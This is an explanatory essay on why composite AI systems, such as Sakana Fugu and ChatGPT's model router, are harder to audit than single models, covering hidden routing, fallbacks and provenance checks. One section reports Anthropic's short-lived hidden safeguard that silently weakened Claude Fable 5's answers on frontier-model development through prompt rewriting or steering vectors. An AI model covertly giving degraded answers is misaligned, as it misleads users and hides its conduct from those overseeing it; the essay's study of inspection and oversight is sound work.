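# Why AI systems with hidden internal coordination are harder to inspect than single models

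## How several models come to look like one

Many AI products named after one model consist of several. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text in reply to text. A *composite system* combines several such models, or a model and other programs such as a search tool or a safety filter, to produce one output. Researchers mostly call this a "compound AI system", a term that Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace to a blog post from Berkeley's AI research group. The paper represents such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. A user who types a question sees the answer but not the models, the other components or the design.

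Builders combine models largely to save money and time. A single model does as much work on an easy question as on a hard one. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) ran eight models on 100 school mathematics problems. A small model that runs on one ordinary graphics card solved 78% of them, and the rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times more per question. In their three case studies, composite systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single models while cutting delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. It is less clear how common such systems have become. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said in Business Standard's *Japan's Sakana AI says Fugu Ultra matches Mythos on certain benchmarks* that applied AI products generally work this way now,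 but this is one executive's impression.

Levie was commenting on Sakana Fugu, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched in June 2026. Fugu is a good example because Sakana openly sells it as many models behind one name and has published an unusually full account of how it works. The four current versions are standard Fugu for everyday work, Fugu Ultra for hard problems, Fugu Max for low cost and Fugu Cyber for security work.

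### One request, from endpoint to answer

To use Sakana AI's Fugu, a customer's program sends a request to a single web address, the endpoint. The request names a version of Fugu and contains the question or task. According to the company's launch post, *Sakana Fugu*, the system then handles model selection, delegation, verification and synthesis internally. How it does this depends on the version, and Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes the two that existed in June.

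Standard Fugu only selects. Behind it stands a pool of "workers", most of them well-known models from other companies. A language model processes the incoming request but writes nothing. Its internal state, a long list of numbers, feeds a small add-on network that gives every worker in the pool a score, and the request goes to the worker that the scores pick out. To train the scoring, Sakana ran each worker several times on questions with known answers and averaged the results. If r(i, j) is the average success of worker j on question i, the training target for that worker was

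exp(r(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(r(i, k)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the workers and τ sets how strongly the target favours the best of them. A second round of training then tuned the choices on whole coding tasks. Nowhere in this process does the system write down a reason for its choice. An engineer at Sakana who looked up why a request went to one worker would find a row of scores.

The choice of model can also change in the middle of a job. In one test, standard Fugu had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fetch two bundles of code and try to merge them. When the merge failed, Fugu switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which checked the earlier work and solved the task. A customer watching that session would have seen a single model, Fugu, fail at the merge and then solve the task.

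Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains a subtask in plain language, the number of the worker assigned to it, and an "access list" of the earlier results that worker may read. Sakana's report describes one request, to set up a server from which other computers can install a Python package. Ultra assigned the build to GPT-5.5, which completed it and ran a check that seemed to show the server was reachable. Ultra then asked Opus 4.8 to list everything that could go wrong. Opus found three weaknesses in the build and, more seriously, found that the reachability check was wrong because the reply had come from a leftover server process. Ultra passed these findings to GPT-5.5, which repaired the build.

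A trivia question about the computer game Heroes of Might & Magic III is a better example of synthesis. Ultra had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answer independently. Both were partly wrong, Gemini about a defence statistic and GPT-5.5 about a rule. A second copy of Gemini received both answers, kept the correct part of each and produced the right answer. Sakana chose these cases to show its product at its best, so they illustrate how the system works but not how often it works well.

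The customer gets the output of the last step. If the task involves tools, such as running a command or editing a file, the customer's own program usually carries out those calls, so the customer can see them too. Sakana keeps a record on its side of which worker requested each call, so that it can return each result to the right worker. A single model needs no such record because there is only one possible recipient.

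The system returns a count of tokens, the short chunks of text by which AI companies bill, along with its answer. Sakana AI's technical documentation, *Models*, states that Ultra and Cyber return separate totals for the visible answer and for "orchestration", the work behind it, and that Sakana charges for both at the same price. A customer can therefore tell from the totals that the hidden part of a job was large, but not how many workers took part or which of them used the tokens. Waiting time is a rougher clue. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick, whose usual coding tests took Ultra 30 minutes.

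### What the customer can know and control

Sakana AI says on its product page, *Sakana Fugu*, that the models Fugu selects and the way it coordinates them are proprietary, and that this information is "not exposed by design". The company does report token use and cost for every request.

Customers of standard Fugu can exclude particular models from the pool, for instance because their own rules forbid sending data to a certain company. Ultra and Max have fixed pools, though Sakana offers to discuss special configurations with large customers. The June report named Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as members of Ultra's pool. For the current version, Ultra 2.0, Sakana describes the pool only as a swappable set of open and specialised models, and names three models that are *not* in it. An ordinary Ultra customer who must restrict which companies receive their data therefore can't change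 the pool or check it against a published list.

Sakana AI also continuously updates the pool and retrains the models that do the coordinating, according to its public code repository, *Sakana Fugu*. The plain name "fugu" always points to the latest version. On its price list, *Pricing*, the company announced a fixed version, fugu-v1.0, for 1 December 2026, so that customers could keep the configuration they had. They would still have no list of what that configuration contains.

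Until 5 January 2027, the price of standard Fugu also gives a faint clue about which model answered. Sakana charges the rate of the top-tier model in the customer's pool, whichever model does the work. A customer who has excluded every model but one pays that model's rate and knows it answered. With a larger pool, the rate identifies only the top-tier model in it. After that date, a flat rate applies regardless of the models used, so the price no longer provides this clue.

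### Names for the parts

A *component* is any part of a composite system: a model, a search tool, a filter, a router. The *router* is the component that decides which model handles a request, and standard Fugu is close to a pure example. It chooses a model before any model has tried the question. Gravara and colleagues contrast this with a cascade, which starts with a cheaper model and moves to a stronger one only when a scoring rule rejects the first result. A router avoids the effort a cascade wastes on hard questions, but it can choose the wrong model.

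The *orchestrator* divides a task, assigns the pieces and combines the results, as Ultra does. A *subagent* is a model instance that carries out a piece of the task assigned by another model. Two instances of the same model can have different jobs in one run, like the two Geminis in the game question. Ultra can also call a copy of itself, so the same model can be both orchestrator and subagent.

An *inter-agent message* is an instruction or a result that one model in the system passes to another. Examples are the instruction to list the risks in the server build and the list that Opus returned. Fugu's customers do not see these messages, and a provider can also encrypt them. A *fallback* sends a request to a different model because a filter was triggered, often for safety reasons, or because the first model was unavailable. Sakana advertises that if a company cuts off access to its model,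 Fugu will use other models instead.

The *provider*, here Sakana, runs the system. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its own work or product. An *overseer* is anyone responsible for checking it, such as an auditor or a regulator.

### Why engineers hide what is inside

Customers use Fugu through an application programming interface (API), a published agreement that specifies which requests one program will accept from another and the form of its replies. The calling program cannot request anything the agreement leaves out, and the provider is free to change those parts. Fugu's API copies the formats of OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers whose software already uses one of their models can switch by changing little more than the address, the access key and the model name. However, Fugu accepts but ignores "temperature", the setting that usually controls how much a model's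 answers vary. A customer's limit on output length applies only to Ultra's final response, and the orchestrator keeps its own maximum.

The case for hiding a system's internals is much older than language models. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas published *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, which compares two ways of dividing up a small program. The program took lines of text, rotated each line so that every word came first once, and sorted the results into an index. One version had a module for each stage (reading, rotating, sorting and printing). These modules all depended on how the lines were stored in memory, so changing the storage layout meant rewriting them all. In the other version, only one module depended on the layout, and the rest could get the text only by calling its functions, so the same change affected just that module. Parnas proposed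 finding the design decisions most likely to change and hiding each one inside its own module. Engineers call this *information hiding*, and most large software depends on it.

In a product like Fugu, the choice of models is such a decision. New models appear every few weeks, and prices change. Access can also end overnight, as Sakana pointed out at the launch, citing US export controls on Anthropic's models. If a customer's code doesn't name the worker models, it doesn't have to be rewritten when one becomes unavailable. Sakana itself gives this reason, and a related one, that the complexity of a multi-agent system "never reaches your code".

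Trade secrecy is a separate reason to hide which model was chosen, although outsiders see the same result. Sakana's product is in large part the knowledge of which model to use when, and a competitor who could watch enough choices might copy it. Sakana AI's terms of service (2026), in force since September, forbid customers to reverse engineer the service, analyse its mechanisms, probe it for vulnerabilities or use it to build a competing product. Parnas's argument does not justify this secrecy. His rule keeps other *programs* from depending on a decision that may change, and a system can follow it fully while still logging the name of the chosen model for a person to read.

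Thoughtworks' *Sakana AI's Fugu*, an opinion piece from a software consultancy, illustrates the problem with a toy router of about a dozen lines that prints the name of the chosen model on every call. Thoughtworks objects that Fugu moves routing into a layer that the team building an application neither controls nor observes, although that team knows which actions are destructive and which subtasks a fast model can handle. If something breaks because the router picked a different model, the team cannot find that out. The toy is a joke, as Thoughtworks admits, and choosing well among strong models is hard. Thoughtworks still considers Fugu reasonable for a team that is exploring and has no tests of its own yet, but the objection matters once a team has a real system to maintain.

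### Who can see what in Fugu

Sakana can observe much of its own system, but not all of it. Its privacy policy (Sakana AI, 2026) lists prompts, outputs, timestamps, request identifiers and diagnostic logs among the data it may collect. The policy gives the types of outside firms that may receive personal data but does not name any model company. The terms of service let Sakana use a customer's inputs and outputs but do not oblige it to store them for the customer. A deployer who wants a reliable record therefore has to keep one, and that record will contain only what passed through the API. Sakana also treats its workers as black boxes, so when a worker is another company's model, Sakana sees only that model's inputs and outputs.

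| Who | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User of a product built on Fugu | The answer, as the deployer presents it | That Fugu produced it, unless the deployer says so |
| Developer who writes the code that calls Fugu | Requests, final answers, tool calls, token counts and cost | The models chosen, the subtasks, the workers' replies |
| Deployer | The developer's records, the bills, the pool settings of standard Fugu | The same things as the developer, and the full membership of the Ultra pool |
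| Provider (Sakana AI) | The models chosen, the subtasks, the access lists, the workers' replies | The inner workings of other companies' models |
| Outside auditor | Public documents, and any records the deployer or Sakana hands over | Everything else; the terms forbid a customer to probe the service |

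## What makes a composite system harder to inspect, and when it is easier

An inspector testing a single model that does not change knows what is under test, because the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) stay the same. If an answer looks wrong, the inspector can send the same question a thousand times and count how often the fault returns. One company owns the model and can answer questions about it. Few commercial models offer all three advantages, since a company can update a model without changing its name. But a composite system can lack all of them.

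### Where the difficulty comes from

The inspector may not know what the components are. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that the number of components depends on who is looking. A content moderation service may look like one component to an outside auditor, while the staff who run it work with a model, several filters and a queue for human review. Companies inside the system may not know much more. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, draw AI products as graphs, with an arrow from each model or dataset to whatever someone builds from it. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers. If two components further back share a dataset, the company may never learn of it or know to check for the errors this can cause.

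The components can also vary by request. Posts that a moderation service flags go to one set of programs, and the rest go to another. An AI agent that picks its own tools puts together a slightly different system for every task. An inspector who repeats a question may therefore be testing a different set of components the second time. If the two answers differ, the cause could be one model's ordinary randomness or a switch between two models, and the inspector can't tell which from the answers alone.

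Components interact, so the whole can fail while every part appears to work. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 incident reports and describes a system in which a search tool found documents and a model wrote answers from them. After someone rebuilt the search index, 40% of the documents it returned were irrelevant, but the model still wrote fluent answers from them. Every automatic check passed, because each one measured the speed or error rate of a single component. The system's score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for eleven days. Across the collection, silent failures like this took an average of 4.2 days to detect, while crashes took 12 minutes. These figures are illustrative at best, because the sample is small, a few organisations supplied a third of it anonymously, and one incident depends on a difference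 between two numbers that ordinary computers store as the same number.

Finally, the components often belong to different companies, which change them on their own schedules. An update to one model can break a product built on it, and as Hopkins and colleagues note, the product's maker may have no way to undo the effect. A company can also lose access to a model altogether. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) mentions Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. An inspector's test results can go out of date whenever any owner changes a component, and getting a full set of records may require permission from every owner. Even identifying the owners can be hard. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026),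 researchers understand the layers of the AI industry increasingly well but know much less about the links between the companies in it.

A given system may have only some of these problems. A hospital that runs three open models on its own computers, always in the same order, knows which models it is using and controls their updates, but it still has to worry about how the models interact.

### Configurations and errors in numbers

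If a system has N positions and any of M models can fill each one, there are M^N ways to assign models to positions. A full five-step plan in Fugu Ultra, with the three models in its June pool, allows 3^5 = 243 assignments, before counting differences in the instructions.

The number of possible configurations soon becomes too large to test. In *SCOPE*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for cheap combinations of models for three data-processing systems, with 23 candidate models for each position. The system with three positions had 12,167 configurations, the one with four had 279,841 and the one with five had 6,436,343. Testing one configuration of the four-position system on 500 questions could cost around $12, and at that price testing them all would cost about $3.4 million. The true total would be lower because most combinations use cheaper models, but still far beyond a normal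 audit budget.

Huang's group avoided most of this work by dropping weak candidates early. In one task, they eliminated 79% of the configurations they tried after 40 questions. That works for a developer, who needs to find one good configuration, but an inspector may need to know that *no* configuration the router can select behaves badly. The number of possible configurations doesn't matter if the provider fixes one and says what it is, because the inspector then has only one system to test.

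Errors multiply in a similar way. A system that runs five steps in sequence, each right 98% of the time, is right about 90% of the time (0.98^5) if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. With twenty steps, the figure is 67%. When the five-step system gives a wrong answer, exactly one step is at fault 96% of the time, but an inspector can't tell which one from the answer alone.

The assumption that failures are independent matters less than one might expect. If the failures never fell on the same request, the total would still be 90%, and if they always did, it would be 98%. A bigger problem is that the 98% figure for each component probably comes from testing it alone, on clean inputs. If each step is right only 95% of the time when it works from another model's output, the total falls to 77%. However, a check that catches and repairs half of the errors at each step raises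 the total from 90% to 95%.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget throughout. Systems amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 when several agents worked separately and nothing checked their results, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent checked the results before combining them. So a system's structure, which the customer often cannot see, greatly affects how far one mistake spreads. The exact factors are specific to the 2025 models and six sets of tasks tested.

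### Opacity and concealment

Some of what is hidden from an inspector is hidden from everyone. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. A company or state may keep a system secret, people may lack the training to read the code, or a machine-learning system may work in a way so unlike human reasoning that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

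Cofone's June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* makes nearly the same division and argues that deliberate secrecy matters most. Its main example is nH Predict, a program that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against a refusal of cover won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. The company had both figures and could have published them without revealing any code or explaining a single prediction. Cofone concludes that withholding such information is a policy decision and should be judged as one.

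The same distinction applies to the parts of a composite system:

| What the inspector cannot see | Reason | Who could reveal it today |
|---|---|---|
| How a model's weights lead to an answer | Researchers can interpret only fragments of the computation | Nobody |
| Why a learned router favours one model | The router's weights are just as hard to interpret | Nobody in full, though the provider could publish the scores |
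| Which model answered | The provider does not say | The provider |
| What the components wrote to each other | The provider does not pass it on | The provider, if it keeps the messages |
| The hidden instructions and filters of a rented model | The model's owner keeps them secret | The owner, and often not the provider |

A composite system mostly adds concealment to this table, since a single model's weights are already unreadable. Concealment is easier to remove, because a contract, a law or a change of policy can end it, but none of these can make weights readable. The provider may have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a trade secret, but it can state them so that others can weigh them.

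Disclosure would not remove all of the added difficulty, though. Kim and colleagues built their own systems and could measure how much the agents communicated and how errors spread, but their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on data it had not been fitted to. It did better at the narrower task of picking the best team structure, which it did in 87% of the cases it had not been fitted to. An inspector with complete records of a composite system would still have to run it to find out how well it works.

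### The cascade argument

Neumann and Singh make the fullest case against testing parts separately in their March 2026 paper. They use the word *cascade* for the process in which each component acts on what others have produced, so that the effects accumulate. A component may add information, as a search tool does, change the model's behaviour through standing instructions, bring in a user's history, remove forbidden content or reformat the answer. Each can strengthen, weaken or cancel what another has done. Because different companies control different components, usually none of them can observe the whole cascade.

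One example is a chatbot that an employer provides for mental health support. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies all this as a crisis. A language model then receives the crisis plan and writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about an employee who was having a bad day. Someone could test the language model thoroughly and find no fault, because it responded well to the information it received.

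The paper concludes from this that the two usual kinds of audit leave a gap. Audits of a model measure its abilities, or vary one component, such as the standing instructions, while holding the rest fixed, so they miss effects that appear only when components are combined. Audits of a finished application examine its outputs. They may detect that something went wrong, but often cannot identify which combination of components caused it. Neumann and Singh want audits that also follow the intermediate steps.

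The logic is sound, but the paper offers little evidence of how often such cascades occur or how much harm they do. It contains no experiment, only an invented chatbot and a short survey of the literature on audits. The paper cites Hopkins and colleagues for the point that performance declines along chains of small models, but their experiment measured how accurately a company at the end of a chain can explain a result.

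The experiment is still useful here. Imagine a hiring tool that relies on other companies' services to read and score applications. The employer must explain to a rejected applicant which facts counted against them. A common method is to change the inputs slightly, watch how the output moves, and fit a straight-line approximation. Each company can do this for its own model but not for the models it rents. So each passes its approximation down the chain, and the last company multiplies them together, as the chain rule of calculus prescribes. The errors multiply too. If e_start is the average squared error in the explanation from the first company and e_end is the error after a chain of d models, then under the authors' assumptions

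e_end ≤ C^(d−1) · e_start + K · (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2)),

where C and K are constants that depend on the models and on the quality of each approximation. If C is greater than 1, the limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and the authors show that errors can actually reach it.

They then tested the idea in 50 trials on small neural networks with artificial data. In longer and wider chains, the pieced-together explanation differed more from one computed with access to the whole system. An applicant who followed the pieced-together explanation would have had to change more about their application to get a different result. These were toy models, and explanation is only one of an inspector's tasks. But the comparison is unusually clean, because both explanations concern the same system and differ only in how much of it someone could query.

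Davis and colleagues provide better evidence that audits neglect combinations. Their searches and their own files produced 4,259 documents on AI auditing, including duplicates, but only 58 examined how the parts of a system fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. They also cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI concerned the model and 3% concerned the full system. Their search ended in November 2024, so newer work may have narrowed the gap. This neglect doesn't show that composite systems are harder to inspect. Auditors may have tested few of them because the systems were new or because auditors weren't given access.

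### Why separate parts can make inspection easier

There is also a strong argument that composite systems are easier to inspect. When a single model gets something wrong internally, the error lies somewhere in billions of arithmetic operations, most of which nobody can interpret. An orchestrator's bad instruction to a subagent is often a sentence in plain English, so someone with access to the messages can read it, compare it with the reply and see where the work went wrong. They can also replace one component and run the task again, which nobody can do nearly as cleanly with a region of a neural network.

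Dividing a task between models can make faults easier to find. The best support for this comes from *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025). In one system it describes, a first model found an entry in a table of 200 small arithmetic problems, and a second model solved it. The problems had the form "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1, so the answer is 49. Every model tested in both positions at once did poorly, and the messages between the positions showed why. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but then treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arithmetic perfectly but picked out wrong entries. An inspector who saw only the final answers could not have told why either system did poorly. With Claude in the first position and Gemini in the second, the system answered every question correctly.

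The researchers automated this procedure. Their program, LLMSelector, takes one position at a time, tries each candidate model there and has another language model judge how well the candidate did that position's job. With three positions and four candidates, it tests 3 × 4 = 12 placements instead of 64 configurations. With five positions and 23 candidates, it tests 115 instead of more than six million.

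The shortcut depends on the positions not affecting each other much. The best model for one position must remain the best whatever fills the others, and an improvement in one must not make another worse. Chen and colleagues concede that this is not always true, though their method still worked well in their tests. Huang and colleagues write that assumptions of this kind "rarely hold in practice". When they tested systems on turning questions into database queries, a mix of models scored 0.41, against 0.34 for GPT-5.2 in every position, and cost 3% as much. This shows that the most expensive model is not the best choice for every position, but it does not refute LLMSelector's assumption, which allows a different ranking of models at each position.

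People also call AI components inseparable in two different senses. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI supply chains to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, which stay intact when taken apart. Their example is a model that a company trains further on new data, so that the old and new influences mix in the same weights and are hard to separate. Neumann and Singh use the same comparison for systems whose components influence each other through loops and repeated calls while they run. Those components are still separate programs, and an engineer can remove one even when their effects are tangled. The strongest form of inseparability therefore comes from training, and a single model has it too.

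When an agent passes work to another, it has to compress what it has learned into a message, and Kim and colleagues point out that some context gets lost. A single agent keeps its whole working history in one place, and if it writes out its reasoning, it also leaves text that a person can read. The readable messages in a composite system are therefore a bigger advantage over a single model that returns only an answer than over one that shows its reasoning.

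### Access to the interfaces

All of this assumes that the inspector can see the *interfaces*, the points where one component passes something to another. LLMSelector's judge model receives the system's plan, the question, the correct answer, and the inputs and outputs of every position. Without those inputs and outputs, it could not have distinguished Claude's mistake from Gemini's.

To find the cause of an error, an inspector needs to be able to change the messages as well as read them. A log may show that a search tool returned a poor document just before a model gave a wrong answer, but the model might have given the same answer with a better document. To find out, the inspector has to replace the document, keep everything else the same and run that step again. So the objection holds when someone can both read what passes through the interfaces and change one thing at a time. An inspector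 who can only read the messages can find possible causes but often cannot prove which one is responsible. If the inspector can do neither, the composite system is a black box like a single model, except that its contents may vary from one request to the next.

The same system can therefore be easier for one person to inspect than for another. A team that builds its own system can record every message and swap components freely, even when it rents the models from other companies, but a customer of a sealed product can do neither. Outside auditors usually depend on the access the owner grants them. In the review by Davis and colleagues, nearly three quarters of the audits took an internal approach, and only about a quarter involved outside suppliers. Davis and colleagues think access partly explains why developers and managers so often do the auditing themselves.

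Access to a composite system does not guarantee access to the inside of each component, because a component can itself be a composite system. For example, a company might build an open, well-recorded system of five components, one of which is Fugu. Its engineers could read every message sent to Fugu and every answer it returned. If Fugu were at fault, they could replace it, but they could not see which of its models had failed.

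## Finding out which model answered

To explain a bad answer, an inspector first has to know which model wrote it. If a product contains only one model, the inspector just has to find out which version was running. In a composite system, any model the system can call may have written the answer, and the model named on the product may not have been involved.

### How a request changes hands

The router in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot chooses a model based on how complex the request is and which models are available at that moment, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026). The candidates include models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the same question can go to one company's model in the morning and the other's in the afternoon, even if none of the models has changed.

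A fallback overrides the user's or router's choice of model. It can happen because a filter was triggered, the chosen model is unavailable, or the user has reached a usage limit. (A bug can also send a request to the wrong model.) The provider's software makes the switch and can easily record it, but an inspector needs the provider to include that record with the answer. Some providers publish only that switches happen, without identifying which model wrote a particular answer.

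### The ChatGPT router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model took over, so an answer from "GPT-5" could have come from any of four models.

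OpenAI kept training the router on live data, including how often users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct. If an inspector repeated a test a month later, the router could send it to a different model even if OpenAI had not changed any of the models.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and brought back an older model, GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Users who picked a model by hand then seemed to know which one would answer, but only for a few weeks. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations, such as those with a user in acute distress, to reasoning models "regardless of which model a person first selected", as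 quoted by the blogger Reece (2025).

Users noticed the switches in late September. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, posted on 27 September, lex-au reported that ChatGPT was sending some prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The evidence was telemetry, the technical data an app exchanges with its servers. This is one user's account, but The Decoder also reported that users had identified such a model. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), he said that the system switched models one message at a time for "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

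OpenAI had announced the routing, though for a narrower set of conversations, but did not label individual answers. Users could not turn the routing off. One complaint in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the model menu "basically UI theater". OpenAI had a serious reason to send a person in distress to a more careful model, but that does not explain why the app did not label those answers.

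Since then, OpenAI has largely withdrawn the router for hard questions but kept the one for safety. The next version, GPT-5.1, still had an Auto mode that routed each query, according to Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for users of its free plan and its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of reporting by Wired, reports that the router had raised the share of free users on reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but that daily use of ChatGPT suffered because people preferred a quick answer to a better one.

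By March 2026 users had to turn Auto on in a settings menu (The Decoder, *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*). On 14 September 2026 OpenAI retired the automatic switch for the paid Plus and Pro plans too, though ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The dispute over GPT-4o had ended by then because OpenAI had removed that model from ChatGPT in February (OpenAI, *Model release notes*, 2026).

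ChatGPT users can now learn more from the documentation about which model answered than they could in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that when a user selects "GPT-6" from the menu, GPT-6 Sol handles four of the thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra handles the highest. It also names the model that takes over when subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. For users who reach some other limits, it states only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model".

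Labels and employers' settings can also obscure which model answered. In workplace accounts, the model behind the label "Instant" can change as new models appear, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise models limit*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* describes a setting that let an employer redirect Auto's reasoning requests to a smaller model for everyone in a workspace. An employee who wanted to know which model had answered would then have needed to ask the employer as well as OpenAI.

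A label that correctly names the model that wrote a reply can still omit other models that contributed to it. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes a separate model that writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can draw on in a later conversation.

### Claude Fable 5's visible and hidden safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the two models share the same weights. Mythos went to a few trusted partners, while Fable was for general use and had extra filters. Many accounts of the launch confuse two safeguards that worked differently.

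The visible safeguard was a fallback to an older, weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 answered when a filter detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The same happened with attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's apps, a notice told the user which model had replied.

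The hidden safeguard covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the software that trains them. According to the original card, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Fable 5 still answered, but less well. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, preserves the card's list of methods for weakening the answers, which Anthropic has since removed. Anthropic could rewrite the prompt, use "steering vectors" (numbers added to the model's internal state to push its behaviour in one direction) or attach a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

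*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, which the original card ruled out. The safeguard still silently gave users a different configuration from the one they had chosen.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and revised the card on 11 June. Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests.

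| Topic of the request | In Anthropic's apps | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | Anthropic refuses the request and gives a reason; a developer can opt in to a fallback, which the response records |
| Frontier model development, at launch | Fable 5 answers less well, without notice | Fable 5 answers less well, without notice |
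| Frontier model development, after the change | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | Refusal with a reason, or the recorded fallback |

Anthropic restricted this work because it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. It also told Fortune that it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives. In the same statement, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

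*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who objected for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a tool "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Telling users about the restriction would not address his objection, and Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by contrast, considers the restriction legitimate and only its concealment a serious mistake.

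Anthropic's reasoning about probing is plausible, because a determined user can learn from a notice which wording to avoid. The company also warned of more false positives while it refined the new filters. But because the safeguard was hidden, a researcher who got a weak answer could not tell whether a filter had triggered or the problem was hard, and so had no reason to complain. The claim of few false positives therefore rested on Anthropic's own measurements.

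With the visible fallback, several models are easier to inspect than one. A switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is a distinct event that a program can record, and an inspector can then use the label to identify which model to test. The hidden safeguard altered Fable 5 from inside and left no comparable record for outsiders to check.

Anyone who tests the product under its own name still has to check whether another model answered. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the filters sent those requests to Opus 4.8. A tester who ignored the notices of the switch would have recorded Opus 4.8's ability as Fable 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards.

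### The name in the response and the model's own word

If the provider gives no notice, the easiest evidence to check is the model name that an API usually returns with each answer. The provider's software writes this name, rather than the model. If the provider is honest, the name can identify the model that answered, as it does for a developer who opts in to Fable 5's fallback, but a dishonest provider can put any name there. An accurate name can also be too broad to identify the model, like "fugu", which covers every model in Sakana's pool.

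Another easy test is to ask the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put questions such as "Who are you?" 500 times to each of four open models (models whose weights anyone can download). The answers included at most the model's family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Fewer than 5% of answers about size or numerical precision were right. The test therefore cannot detect a provider replacing a large model with a small one from the same family, which is the money-saving swap least likely to be discovered.

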